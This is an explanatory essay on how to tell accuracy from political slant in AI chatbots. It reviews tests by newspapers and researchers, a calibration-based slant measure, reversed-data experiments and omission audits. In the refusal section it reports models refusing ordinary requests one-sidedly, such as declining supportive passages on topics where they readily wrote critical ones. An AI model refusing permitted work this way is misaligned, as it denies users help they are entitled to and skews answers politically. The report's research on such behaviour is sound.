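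The researchers also instructed the models to be neutral. The new answers used more words such as "complex" and "balance", and participants found them less slanted and better in quality. A Google model's answer on the death penalty gave strong arguments from both sides and included the fact that the states are divided, which is a good way to answer a question of value.

The same instruction could do harm on a factual question. If a model followed it by calling the effect of immigration on local crime "complex" and giving both sides equal space, readers might like the answer more but learn less from it. The study measured how people perceived the answers, so it can't show whether neutrality made the answers more or less accurate. Hall recognizes the risk and gives an example from February 2024, when someone asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and the model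 left it to each person to decide.

### The Washington Post's 30-word answers

The Washington Post took the questions for its June 2026 test from this study. Schaul (2026) explains the method in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* The Post told each model to use no more than 30 words, write at a ninth-grade level, avoid the first person and not give "the essay" a title. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The Post also asked every question five times and found the results fairly stable.

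| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

The rest of Gemini's answers presented both sides. GPT-5.5 gave only right-leaning arguments in one answer. OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings, and Anthropic objected that the test doesn't reflect how most people use Claude, which normally has more room for context.

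The word limit is the most obvious weakness. One critic reran the test on GPT-5.5 under the Post's conditions and got a similar result. The share of left-only answers then fell to 62% without the word limit and to 34% without any of the Post's instructions. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share fell from 38% to 16.7% and then to 9.3%. Mentioning an essay may also have mattered, because essays often argue for one side, but that effect was within the margin of error.

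The Post also counted some positions as right-leaning that few conservatives hold. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favour, which helped its score for balance. The critic kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. When the critic also removed the Post's instructions, GPT-5.5's left-only share dropped to 15.8% and Claude's to zero.

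These problems seriously weaken the 80% figure as a description of what ChatGPT's users see, but they don't show that GPT-5.5 has no lean. A tight word limit forces a model to drop something, but a model without a lean should drop the left's arguments about as often as the right's. GPT-5.5 almost always dropped the right's, while Gemini fitted both into 30 words. The critic also used AI judges to look for subtler preferences. In the version of the test most favourable to the models, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers still favoured the left at least slightly, as did 29.5% of Claude's.

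Another objection, which The Decoder pointed out, is that right-leaning positions on some of the topics conflict with scientific consensus, so a model would have to weaken the facts to include them. Tariffs are a possible example. There is a lot of evidence that they tend to do economic harm, and before Trump many Republicans cited it. An accurate model that gave this evidence in 30 words could be scored as left-only. So the ideal score isn't necessarily 100% "both sides", and it depends on the questions chosen. But there is no factual reason to argue only for abolishing the death penalty, as GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model did.

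A model can also pass the Post's test without being neutral. If it always mentioned the right's best argument and then recommended the left's policy, every answer would count as presenting both sides.

### Which test questions have a correct answer?

The table sorts examples from the tests by whether evidence could settle them. The Post reused the slant study's questions, so the two share a row.

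| Test | Mostly empirical | Mostly about values | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | What research supports a claim about crime | Essays for and against abortion rights | Democratic and Republican healthcare policies |
| OpenAI | "Are young moms happy?" | Whether women should make their own reproductive choices | "What are the biggest costs of an open US border with Mexico?" |
| Slant study and the Post | No clear example | Conquering territory for resources | The death penalty; tariffs |

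The sorting is a judgement, and the Anthropic entries in the first two columns apply types of request that Anthropic has published to particular topics. Many political questions belong in the last column. OpenAI's question about the border asks for costs, which economists can estimate. But it also assumes that the border is open, and a model may need to correct that. Deciding which costs are "biggest" involves comparing money with things such as safety or family separation. A single score for the whole answer doesn't show whether the model got a fact wrong, failed to correct the premise or imposed its own priorities.

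Forum AI handles this better in *NewsBench*. Its graders classify each prompt as factual, loaded, normative (about values), open-ended or a direct instruction, then apply different rules to each type. For example, a model should correct a loaded premise without overcorrecting, and give a balanced answer to a normative question. Experts who applied the neutrality rules agreed fairly well, with a score of 0.72 out of 1. But Forum AI keeps its full decision procedure private, so outsiders can't check how it classifies a disputed question.

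### Models that pass one test and fail another

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, 2026) tests models by asking them to argue for and against matched subjects, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism. It scores sentiment consistency, which is whether the model uses similar rhetoric and framing for both subjects, and helpfulness consistency, which is whether it gives direct and substantial answers. A model can look fair on one measure and not on the other. A model that hedges on everything does well on sentiment consistency and badly on helpfulness consistency, while one that enthusiastically adopts whatever position the user requests does the reverse.

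Three models took this test, the Post's test and NewsBench in the same versions:

| Model | Left-only answers (Post) | Neutral answers (NewsBench) | Sentiment consistency (Phan and colleagues) | Helpfulness consistency (Phan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 74.8% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 83.0% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 70.1% | 25.2% | 71.5% |

Gemini looks far more balanced than GPT-5.5 in the Post's test, but the two score nearly the same on sentiment consistency. Grok gave more left-only than right-only answers to the Post's questions, yet its neutrality failures on NewsBench mostly favoured the right, so the direction of its apparent bias depends on the test.

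Claude's results also differ between tests. Opus 4.7 scored 95% on Anthropic's paired prompts, but its close successor, Opus 4.8, gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers to the Post. Both results can be right, because a model may argue equally well for either side when a user names the side and still lean left when the user just asks a question.

Tests that force a model to choose give the most extreme results. Convovo, a research studio led by a Cornell professor, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the 2026 midterms and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. These choices can't be defended as factually correct, because whom to vote for depends on the voter's values.

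*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) reports preliminary results from 160 Americans who asked election questions in their own ChatGPT accounts just before the midterms, with the memory of past conversations switched on and then off. AI judges found an outright recommendation in only two of 576 answers about how to vote. With memory on, answers moved slightly toward the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations, seemingly because of what they emphasized. The usual tests miss this kind of slant because testers normally use accounts with no history.

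Older methods have similar problems. The Political Compass Test, a popular quiz, places people on a political map based on whether they agree with a list of statements. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave it to eight models in 300 configurations. Most leaned left and libertarian on average, but their positions shifted considerably with the language, instructions and answer format.

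*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) combines the Political Compass and similar quizzes with three other methods. One counts phrases that either party uses unusually often in Congress, such as "minimum wage" for Democrats and "tax increases" for Republicans. An accurate answer about whether the minimum wage reduces hiring can hardly avoid the Democratic phrase, even if its conclusion helps Republicans. Rozado's combined ranking placed an early Grok among the least biased models and two Gemini models among the most biased. Within months, the slant study ranked xAI second for left-leaning slant and Google last. The two studies tested different model versions, so their methods may not be the only reason the rankings differ.

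The same companies' models can look quite different outside the United States. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), from a team led by Chalmers University of Technology, compared about 148,000 AI-written texts on 107 Swedish issues with the positions of Sweden's parties. Most models usually ended up near the middle, GPT was mostly neutral, and Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender. But the middle depends on where a country's parties stand, so if they disagreed about whether crime had risen, the correct answer could be at either end.

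When the evidence on a question favours the left, an accurate model and a model that always sides with the left can give the same answer. Any of these tests would then give both models the same score. An evaluator can distinguish them only by also asking questions on which the evidence favours the right, and by knowing what the evidence is.

The problem becomes more serious when developers train models to improve their scores. Phan and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, raising its sentiment consistency from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%. For part of the training, they generated a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic and gave the highest reward for balance to answers midway between them. This is sensible for a question such as whether liberty matters more than equality. But when the topic depends on a fact that only one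 of the two answers gets right, the reward is highest for false balance.

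## How can an evaluator tell accuracy from slant?

An evaluator can separate accuracy from slant by comparing how confident a model is in each side's claims with how often those claims are true. The evaluator needs a set of factual claims, an answer key, and a judgement about which side each claim would help if it were true. For that judgement, the evaluator could use Garrett and Bond's method of asking both Democrats and Republicans which party a statement helped.

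An evaluator can't tell accuracy from slant using a combined failure rate alone. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time. That figure would be the same whether the errors all helped one party or helped both equally.

### A measure of slant

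For each claim, let $p$ be the model's probability that the claim is true. Let $y$ be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The error $p - y$ is positive when the model gives a claim too much credit and negative when it gives too little. Slant is the difference between the average errors on the two sides:

$$D = \text{mean}_{\text{left}}(p - y) - \text{mean}_{\text{right}}(p - y)$$

"Left" here means the claims whose truth would help the left, and "right" those whose truth would help the right. A positive $D$ means the model overrates the left's claims relative to the right's.

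Suppose there are 100 claims per side, and 60 of the left-helping claims and 40 of the right-helping ones are true. Three models judge all 200:

| Model | Average $p$, left-helping | Average $p$, right-helping | Error, left | Error, right | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.35 | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.10 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.10 | +0.10 | −0.20 |

Model A is more confident in the left's claims than in the right's, but only as much as the facts justify. Model B favours the left's claims more than the facts justify. Model C's developer has forced it to give both sides' claims the same average confidence. Model C therefore has no skew, but it has the most slant of the three because its confidence is furthest from what the facts justify.

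Rearranging the formula shows why:

$$D = (\bar{p}_{\text{left}} - \bar{p}_{\text{right}}) - (\bar{y}_{\text{left}} - \bar{y}_{\text{right}})$$

The first bracket is the model's directional skew and the second is the skew in the facts. In most of the company and newspaper tests, evaluators measure only something like the first bracket and treat zero as ideal, which is right only if the skew in the facts is also zero.

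### Errors that $D$ can hide

Because $D$ is built from averages, opposite mistakes can cancel out. Suppose another model judges the same 200 claims like this:

| Claims | Model's probability | Share actually true |
|---|---|---|
| 50 left-helping | 90% | 70% |
| 50 left-helping | 30% | 50% |
| 50 right-helping | 60% | 60% |
| 50 right-helping | 20% | 20% |

The model's average probability is 0.60 for claims that help the left and 0.40 for claims that help the right, so $D$ is zero. But among the claims that help the left, it gives too high a probability to those it finds likely and too low a probability to those it finds unlikely, while its probabilities for claims that help the right are perfectly calibrated.

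A calibration curve would show this. The evaluator groups claims by the probability the model gave them, then plots the share of each group that were true. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of forecasting, includes such curves for its best- and worst-calibrated models. To find slant, the evaluator needs a separate curve for each side, because a single curve for all 200 claims would mix the accurate half of the table with the inaccurate half.

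A model can have good calibration curves for both sides and still be prejudiced. Suppose a model gives every left-helping claim a 60% chance of being true and every right-helping claim a 40% chance, and these figures match the share of claims that are true on each side. Its $D$ is zero and it is perfectly calibrated on each side, but it judges claims entirely by whom they help.

A model that ignores politics might give every true claim a probability of 90% and every false claim 10%. Its average error is then −0.02 on the left's claims and +0.02 on the right's, so $D$ is −0.04. The model looks slightly slanted to the right, even though a claim's side has no effect on the probability it gets. This happens because more of the left's claims are true, so the model's uncertainty lowers the probability of more of them.

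An evaluator can tell these two models apart by comparing true claims with true claims and false with false. The prejudiced model gives the left's true claims 20 points more credit than the right's, which is a congruence bias. The other model has no such gap. Both measures are worth reporting, but no realistic model can score zero on both when the facts are one-sided. If a model gives true claims an average probability of $a$ and false claims an average of $b$, whichever side they help, then in this example

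$$D = -0.2\,(1 - a + b),$$

which is zero only if the model is certain and correct about every claim.

Ordinary weaknesses can therefore look like political bias. *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025) found that GPT and GLM models judged true claims more accurately than false ones. If the model that ignores politics gave false claims 30% instead of 10%, its $D$ would double to −0.08. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) reports that language models systematically fail on counter-intuitive findings about policy. If one side's true claims are more often counter-intuitive, a model will underrate that side for a reason unrelated to politics. Matching the claims for difficulty, as Lee and colleagues did in their economics test, reduces this problem, but it doesn't remove the slant from the model's answers. Answers that underrate the right's claims misinform users whatever the cause.

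### How many claims does a test need?

If $p - y$ has a standard deviation of 0.3 and there are $n$ independent claims per side, the standard error of $D$ is

$$0.3\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

With 100 claims per side, the standard error is 0.042. Model B's score of +0.10 would be 2.4 standard errors from zero, which is reasonable evidence of slant, but a score of +0.03 would be indistinguishable from chance. The evaluator would need about 800 claims per side for 0.03 to reach two standard errors. Even then, a model whose true slant was 0.03 would score that high only about half the time. Raising that to 80% takes nearly 1,600 claims per side.

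These figures assume the claims are independent. Ten claims based on the same few immigration studies provide much less information than ten on unrelated subjects, and asking about the same issue many times doesn't solve this. *IssueBench* (2025) offers millions of realistic writing requests for testing models, and found that every model it tested leaned toward the Democrats. But that finding rests on 20 issues, the only ones for which the study collected data on the views of each party's voters.

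Repetition is still useful because an evaluator who puts each claim to a model in only one wording may be measuring the effect of that wording. *Clash of Languages* measured where a model's neutral texts fell between its own arguments for and against a position. Differences between prompts with the same model, language and topic accounted for 88% of the variation. Most of that came from how the request was worded, since the split didn't change when the researchers removed the randomness from the models' output.

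### When the answer key is wrong

Suppose the key for the 200 claims wrongly marks five true right-helping claims as false, so it lists 40 of the right-helping claims as true instead of 45. Model A still averages 0.40 on those claims and appears to have a $D$ of zero. Its real error on them is 0.40 − 0.45 = −0.05, so its true $D$ is +0.05. Five bad entries would therefore hide a slant larger than the one the 800-claim test was meant to detect. A bigger test wouldn't help if the same share of its entries were wrong.

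The mistake shifts every model's score by the same amount, though, because the key enters the formula only through the second bracket, which doesn't depend on the model. With the corrected key, Model B moves from +0.10 to +0.15 and Model C from −0.20 to −0.15, so the gap between them stays the same. An evaluator can therefore still use a disputed key to tell which of two models is further left, but not whether either is unslanted.

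An evaluator can score the same answers again with keys from different sources, such as fact-checkers, a politically balanced panel and official data. If $D$ has the same sign with every key, critics can't blame the slant on one key's politics. If the sign changes, the evaluator should look at the claims on which the keys disagree. There may be few of these, since even the left- and right-sourced chatbots in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* judged the great majority of headlines correctly.

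In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) compared models' daily predictions of how voters would view Kamala Harris and Donald Trump in 2024 with five polls from different organizations. All nine model configurations in the Harris analysis predicted that she would be more popular than the polls found. The median prediction was about 60% favourable, roughly 10 to 15 points above the poll average. Internet access didn't consistently make the predictions more accurate. The errors on Trump were smaller, and whether a model overrated or underrated him depended on the poll. A claim that models were unfair to Trump would therefore depend on which pollster the evaluator trusts, unlike the finding that they overestimated Harris's popularity.

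These models were from 2024, and some refused to answer. Claude 3 Haiku declined to make predictions about Harris but not about Trump, so the models that did answer may be unrepresentative. Competing answer keys can also share an error. Polls underestimated Trump's support in both 2016 and 2020, and in early 2020 answer keys based on several sources that looked independent would all have marked the COVID-19 lab-leak hypothesis false.

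$D$ can also depend on how doubtful claims are marked. The expert fact-checkers for *NewsBench* marked a claim false only if the evidence clearly contradicted it, and marked all other claims true, including ambiguous ones. The AI judge that applied their standard to thousands of answers tended to err by rejecting claims they had accepted. If one party's claims are vaguer than the other's, switching between these two ways of marking would change $D$ even if the model stayed the same.

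### Who chooses the claims?

An evaluator who sees a model's answers before choosing the claims can produce almost any $D$ by adding and dropping topics. Defining the population of claims first guards against this. For example, an evaluator could take every checkable factual claim made in Congress during one month, draw 1,600 at random, have people from both parties label whom each claim helps, and publish the list before testing any model. The resulting $D$ would describe only what members of Congress said that month, but nobody could accuse the evaluator of picking claims to suit a conclusion.

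The set of questions an evaluator samples from can change the result. Barmettler found that the same models looked progressive on a questionnaire for Swiss election candidates and centrist on real Swiss referendums. Neither result is wrong, because the right test depends on whether the evaluator wants to know how a model handles abstract principles, as in the questionnaire, or concrete proposals, as in the referendums.

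Of the 3,135 prompts in *NewsBench*, 1,500 came from places such as Reddit where people discuss politics, experts wrote 750, and 885 were synthetic. Forum AI used the synthetic prompts partly to balance politically lopsided ones. Balancing makes the test fairer to both sides but less like real use. If people ask far more questions that invite a left-leaning error than a right-leaning one, a balanced set will understate how much slant they encounter.

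Random sampling doesn't help with claims that are badly worded or have no agreed answer. Political opponents could write the questions together instead. Each side would propose claims it believes the other gets wrong, and both would have to agree on the wording, the source that settles the answer and which side the claim helps. They would record any disagreements and finalise the questions before testing. A left-wing co-author would probably have rejected Klein and Buturovic's first economics quiz because most of its questions challenged the left.

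Evaluators have little experience using political opponents to judge language models' answers. *NewsBench* comes close, since Forum AI assembled panels of experts with different outlooks to set its standards, but the panels mainly agreed on how to grade answers. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, 2026) used opponents as judges. It defines a neutral response as one that wins as much approval as possible from people on opposing sides of an issue while keeping their approval balanced. Using 208,152 ratings from 7,434 participants, the study found that the default responses of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal, while Grok's did not. Balanced approval is a good test for questions of value, but on a factual question, an inaccurate compromise could win more balanced approval than the truth.

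Joint authorship also gives each side a reason to veto the truths it finds most embarrassing, if either can veto any claim. Even a slanted model might do well on the remaining claims, since neither side would mind them much. The two sides should therefore publish the vetoed claims and score them separately. They would still miss any error that both sides share.

### Identical data with the politics reversed

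Invented data avoids the dispute over answer keys, because the evaluator sets the right answer. Suppose an evaluator makes up crime figures for cities that did and didn't pass a gun law. In half of the tables, crime falls more where the law passed. In the other half, the labels are switched so that the same numbers show the law failing. If a model reads 95% of the tables correctly when the answer suits the left and only 80% when it suits the right, the difficulty of the arithmetic can't explain the gap, because it is the same in both halves.

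*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) reports a test of this kind on four AI agents, which are models that can write and run their own analysis code. In the medical part, each agent received 20,000 invented health records and had to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The records were identical each time, but Yang described the exposure as alcohol, as a COVID-19 vaccine or only as "exposure X". The exposure was harmful in every dataset. Other parts presented the same election results as American or Venezuelan, and the same military evidence as being about Taiwan or Cyprus. Yang did 1,800 runs in total.

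The label strongly affected most of the agents' answers. GLM-5.2 concluded that the exposure was harmful in 100% of the alcohol runs and 12% of the vaccine runs. The agents also estimated more manipulation in the election when it was labelled Venezuelan. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most consistent. Its yes-or-no answers hardly changed in the medical and military tasks, though they did change in the election task.

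But a different conclusion from the same data isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose the records are 20 times as likely if the exposure causes cancer as if it doesn't. Someone who was already 90% sure that alcohol causes throat cancer should end up more than 99% sure. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance that the vaccine causes it should end up only about 17% sure. Both have followed Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs. A model that knows the real research on vaccines has good reason to distrust a single dataset that conflicts with it.

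So Yang also looked at how the agents reached their conclusions. The correct analysis adjusts for patient differences that existed before the exposure. Adjusting for later events, such as follow-up visits, is a mistake, and in these records it hid much of the harm. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the mistaken analysis as its final answer in 66% of the vaccine runs and 6% of the alcohol runs.

The agent may have assumed that vaccines and alcohol affect later health care differently. To test this, Yang built new records in which the exposure was harmless but the mistaken analysis made it look harmful. Claude now avoided the mistake under both labels, while GLM-5.2 made it in 20% of the alcohol runs and none of the vaccine runs. An agent that preferred a method only when it gave the expected result was doing more than applying its background knowledge. Yang calls the evidence suggestive, and it was clearest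 in the medical task.

Researchers also have difficulty telling accuracy from slant in people. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, propose varying the order of information, since a rational reader should end up with the same belief whichever piece comes first. An evaluator could show a model a party's endorsement before or after the evidence. The test would need a non-political comparison, because language models are sensitive to order for other reasons. *Bayesian or biased?* describes another approach, which is to compare people's final beliefs with what an unbiased Bayesian would believe.

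A simpler solution is to ask "What does this table show?" instead of "Does the vaccine cause cancer?", because the narrower question has a right answer that doesn't depend on prior beliefs. GLM-5.2 found harm in 12% of the vaccine runs at first, in 28% when Yang told it exactly which effect to estimate, and in 46% when Yang also told it which measurements came after the exposure. The rate for alcohol remained at 100%, so clearer instructions removed less than half of the gap.

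In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents pro- or anti-immigration personas to see whether a reader could spot the slant. The agents analysed the survey data that Borjas and Breznau used. Each tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and reported one. The two groups' results were almost the same in the first round and grew apart after that. The final gap was 72% as large as the one between human researchers with opposing views, although that human gap is disputed. A smaller gap appeared even when Miao and colleagues scrambled the data so that immigration had no real connection to attitudes.

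*Inference after coding agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with corrected data and added newer models. Thirteen of 18 anti-immigration agents found a significant negative effect of immigration on support for welfare, and nine of 19 pro-immigration agents found a significant positive one.

Across four subjects, 86% of 160 analyses passed an AI review for major errors, and a majority of human reviewers passed 31 of the 40 they checked. An evaluator who reads only a model's final answer can therefore miss slant that came from trying many methods and keeping a convenient one. However, Miao and colleagues' agents had instructions to hold a view, so the experiment shows how slant could stay hidden but doesn't measure how much slant a model has by default.

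Reversed data can't measure what a model believes about the real world. A model could read every invented table correctly and still give a false crime rate from memory. Swapping real names has a related weakness, because a real name brings in background information that the test doesn't state. *Poli-Bias* (2026) swaps the countries in 61 templates about international conflicts while keeping the stated facts fixed, but a country's record may be a legitimate reason to interpret the same action differently.

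### Forecasts scored after the event

An evaluator can also ask the model to predict whether inflation will exceed 3% by June, say, or whether a court will uphold a law. Nobody can slant the answer key in advance, and the model can't have memorized the answer.

Researchers usually score forecasts with the Brier score, the average of $(p - y)^2$. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always gives 50% gets 0.25. The score combines three things:

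$$\text{Brier} = \text{calibration error} - \text{resolution} + \bar{y}(1 - \bar{y})$$

Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, and the last term measures how unpredictable the events were. Squaring removes the sign of each error, so a low Brier score doesn't show whether the errors favour one political side. To measure that, the evaluator must also label which side each outcome would help and calculate $D$.

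Several research teams have built large enough collections of forecasts to make this look feasible:

| Study | Questions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| *LLM-as-a-Prophet* | 1,367 events | 0.18–0.22 |
| *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) | 300 | 0.227 for Claude Opus 4.5 |
| *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) | Not comparable | 0.135 for OpenAI's o3, against 0.149 for a human crowd |

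The scores can't be compared because the questions differed. The study that tested o3 also found that models were typically overconfident, especially about events they gave a high probability, and that they predicted politics notably better than economics. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) drew 3,000 yes-or-no questions from more than 600,000 resolved ones on the betting site Polymarket.

An evaluator needs more questions for forecasts than for settled facts because forecast errors are larger. A Brier score of 0.20 implies that the errors have a standard deviation of about 0.45 if the average error is close to zero. The evaluator would need almost 1,800 questions per side for a $D$ of 0.03 to reach two standard errors. Breaking the results down by topic is even harder. In the 300-question study, some categories had between one and four questions.

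One election also settles dozens of questions about states, seats and policies at once, mostly in the same party's favour. A careful forecaster who slightly overrated Harris in 2024 would have been wrong in the same direction on nearly all of them and looked slanted to the left. *FlockVote* (2025) used language models to simulate that election and found that most favoured the Democrats when given no further context. One version of Alibaba's Qwen-Max still predicted a Democratic win after the researchers described the candidates in a way designed to favour Trump. That is better evidence of slant than the wrong prediction alone, since the description should have moved the model towards Trump.

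The direction of the error varies between countries. In *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026), simulations of South Korean general elections were too favourable to conservatives by three to five percentage points. A useful forecasting test would cover several elections won by different parties, preferably in different countries. It still would not cover most of what people ask about, since no future event will settle whether rent control damaged housing in the 1990s or why crime fell in 2025.

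### Hedging when the evidence is equally strong

$D$ depends on the probability a model gives, but users mostly read words. A model might assign 80% probability to two claims, yet write "studies show" for one and "some researchers argue" for the other. To test for this, an evaluator needs equally strong evidence on both sides, such as two invented studies with the same sample size, method and margin of error, one supporting a claim that helps the left and the other a claim that helps the right. Raters who can't see which side each claim helps then score how certain the model's summaries sound.

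To tell accuracy from slant, an evaluator needs to compare answers on opposing positions that have equally strong evidence. In *Clash of Languages*, every model hedged more when arguing against a topic's listed position than when arguing for it, by an average of 0.43 points on a five-point scale. But the researchers didn't hold the strength of the evidence constant, so some of the gap could be due to models accurately reflecting the evidence.

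Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, controlled the evidence given to the models. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6 Flash what German and Dutch parties thought about policies in the 2025 elections, and supplied a passage with the answer. They then removed the passage, made it vague or added one that contradicted it, and checked whether the models' answers expressed suitable doubt. In the German test, the average score was 97% with clear evidence, 86% with none, 85% with vague evidence and 80% with contradictory evidence. They also replaced party names with labels such as "Party A". This changed the models' performance, which suggests that their earlier answers had drawn on existing associations with the parties.

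That test covers what parties say rather than whether they are right, but an evaluator could use the same method for factual claims. The method only covers evidence the evaluator supplies. A model that weighs two invented studies fairly might still recall the real research on one side better and hedge accordingly. The evaluator must also score usefulness, so that a model can't pass by hedging on everything.

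Refusals are an extreme form of hedging, and they can distort $D$. Suppose a model declines to judge 20 of the 40 true right-helping claims. Of the 80 right-helping claims left, 20 are true. If the model gives those 80 an average probability of 0.25 and is accurate on the left's claims, $D$ is zero, even though the model never acknowledged half of the right's true claims. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) describes a similar pattern. Without outside sources, Llama 3.1 answered "Not Enough Evidence" for nearly half of the claims it checked. It also refused to write passages supporting some claims about Trump and COVID-19, but readily wrote critical passages on topics where it had refused to write supportive ones. Evaluators should therefore report the refusal rate for each side alongside $D$.

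### Auditing what a model leaves out

A model can have a $D$ of zero, hedge fairly and still mention only the facts that suit one side. An omission audit compares an answer with a list of what it could have included. This is easiest for summaries, because the original text provides the list.

In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) audited five models' summaries of European Parliament debates. They reconstructed each speaker's contribution from the summary alone and compared it with the speech. This let them distinguish leaving a speaker out from misrepresenting what the speaker said, two errors that ordinary measures of summary quality can lump together. The summaries represented left-of-centre parties better, mainly because they included more of what those parties' members said. A test that checked only whether the summaries' statements were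 true would have missed most of that difference.

The models also tended to leave out speeches from the middle of a debate and represented speakers of languages other than English less faithfully. An auditor has to account for both effects before concluding that a model is politically biased, since a party whose members usually speak in the middle would be underrepresented by any of these models, whatever its views. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention didn't help. Summarizing each speech separately and then combining the summaries greatly reduced the effect of speaking order, but the partisan gap persisted.

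Open questions have no original text to compare answers with, so someone must list the findings that matter. For a question about rent control, people on both sides could agree in advance on ten important findings, such as lower rents in controlled homes and worse maintenance. The auditor would then count how often each appeared across many answers. With a similar list for immigration, the model described earlier would fail immediately, because it always gave immigrants' imprisonment rate and never the finding on local crime. The result depends on the list, though, and a short answer can't include everything, so an auditor should compare answers of similar length and give the most important findings more weight.

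The length of a model's answers also affects its apparent error rate. In *NewsBench*, slightly fewer of Claude's answers than Grok's contained a false claim, but Grok made more claims per answer (19 compared with 17) and a smaller share of them were false (3.6% compared with 4.3%). A model can reduce the number of answers that contain an error just by saying less, and if it says less about one side's evidence, its accuracy score will improve as its slant gets worse.

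The sources a model reads can themselves be lopsided. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that AI summaries toned down partisan articles, but not equally for each party. After closely reading 20 of the articles and their 60 summaries, the researchers concluded that at least part of the difference came from how the original articles expressed their partisanship. An auditor who looked only at the summaries would have attributed all of the difference to the AI.

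## How should a model answer when the evidence favours one side?

Developers who agree on the evidence can still disagree about what a model should tell people. Some want it to state the facts whatever their political effect. Others want it to present both sides by default, because it talks to so many people and its makers may be wrong. A middle course is for the model to say which answer the evidence better supports and how confident it is.

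People who favour stating the facts argue that someone who asks whether crime fell deserves an answer. If a model gives a vague answer because the true one helps Democrats, politics has changed its response. Vague answers also reward people who deny the facts, which is what the 1998 plan to recruit sympathetic climate scientists relied on.

Supporters of balance worry more about scale. If a popular chatbot in 2020 had dismissed the idea that Covid-19 came from a laboratory leak, it would have given the same wrong answer to everyone who asked, and its developers might not have noticed, because they would have trusted the same experts. On this view, a company shouldn't settle arguments for a whole country even when it is probably right. Its model should set out the best case for each side and let people decide.

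People who want answers to reflect the weight of evidence, as the BBC and Wikipedia do, take both worries seriously. In early 2020, they would have wanted a model to say that many virologists leaned towards a natural origin for Covid-19 but that nobody had investigated properly. That answer would have been useful at the time, and nobody would have needed to retract it later.

### Which approach makes fewer errors?

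Suppose a model favours one answer to each of 100 disputed factual questions, and 95 of those answers are right. If it states all 100 without qualification, it misleads people on five. If it presents every question as evenly balanced, it never states a wrong answer as fact, but it makes the 95 correct answers look no better than the alternatives.

These failures can be compared using the Brier score, which measures the squared error of forecasts, so lower is better. A flat statement counts as 100% confidence and an even balance as 50%. If a share $q$ of the model's favoured answers are right, its average score is $1-q$ for flat statements, 0.25 for even balance and $q(1-q)$ if it states $q$ as its confidence.

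| Share of favoured answers that are right | Flat statement | Even balance | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.050 | 0.250 | 0.048 |
| 75% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.188 |
| 60% | 0.400 | 0.250 | 0.240 |

Flat statements do better than even balance only if the model is right more than 75% of the time. Stating the model's true confidence never does worse than either. It is nearly the same as stating the facts flatly on well-studied questions and nearly the same as balance where the evidence is unclear, so much of the disagreement between advocates of flat statements and advocates of balance is about which questions have unclear evidence.

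However, the model has to know how reliable it is. If it claims 95% confidence but is right only 75% of the time, its score is 0.228, barely better than even balance. If it were right less than about 72% of the time, it would score worse than even balance.

A model's wide reach doesn't favour balance as clearly as supporters of balance think, because a false balance also reaches everyone who asks. Whichever approach a developer picks, it can make errors easier to catch by having the model's answers include the evidence, the date of any figures and the findings that would change the conclusion.

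### How people respond to direct factual answers

Experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that many people listen when someone tells them they are wrong, if they also get the evidence. This is a reason to doubt the common objection that directness makes people stop listening.

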